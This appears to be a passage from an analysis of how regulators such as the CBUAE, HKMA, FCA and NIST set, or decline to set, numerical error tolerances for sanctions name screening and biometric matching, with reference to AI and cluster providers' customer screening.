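No regulator seems to have set numerical tolerances for a bank's or AI company's whole customer-screening process. The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) has come closest. It tested 30 financial institutions in September 2020 and told all the firms it supervises to meet "global benchmarks". According to its *Sanctions Screening Testing Thematic Review* (2021), the benchmarks for name screening were 97.46% for exact names and 90.59% for altered ones.

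If the scores are detection rates, a bank that just met the second benchmark would miss about 9% of altered names. That would be acceptable for the API provider in the earlier example but not for the cluster provider. The benchmarks also compare firms with their peers rather than being based on the harm a miss would do, and they cover only software. CBUAE set no equivalent limit for false alarms, though it warned that too many can cause staff to overlook true matches.

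The Hong Kong Monetary Authority lets each bank set its own error tolerance. Its *Feedback from Thematic Reviews of AIs' Sanctions Screening Systems* (2018) tells banks to understand their "required level of effectiveness based on risk appetite". ("AIs" here are authorised institutions, mainly banks.) The regulator expects independent testing and warned that testing once a year or every few years was not enough. It also wants banks to document why they put a customer on a list of people whose alerts the software ignores, and to review those lists regularly.

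The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) issued a circular, *Thematic Review of Sanctions Screening Systems*, in March 2026. According to AML Analytics' *Sanctions Screening Regulatory Requirements in 2026*, the circular requires testing at least once a year and recommends hiring an outside firm. The same article reports that Gibraltar's gambling regulator found one company's screening so ineffective that it "had crossed the enforcement threshold", but gives no figure for that threshold.

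Britain's FCA published the results of its own tests but did not use them to set a pass mark. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes findings from a review of sanctions systems and controls* (2026) lists the practices the FCA considered effective, including retesting after changes to sanctions lists or matching software and investigating the cause of each failed match.

Numerical limits are more common for individual technologies. Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* reported that draft guidelines from NIST, the US standards agency, tightened the allowed false match rate for biometric login from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. NIST could set that limit because laboratories can compare millions of pairs of faces or fingerprints whose owners they know, but nobody has a comparable collection of shell companies.
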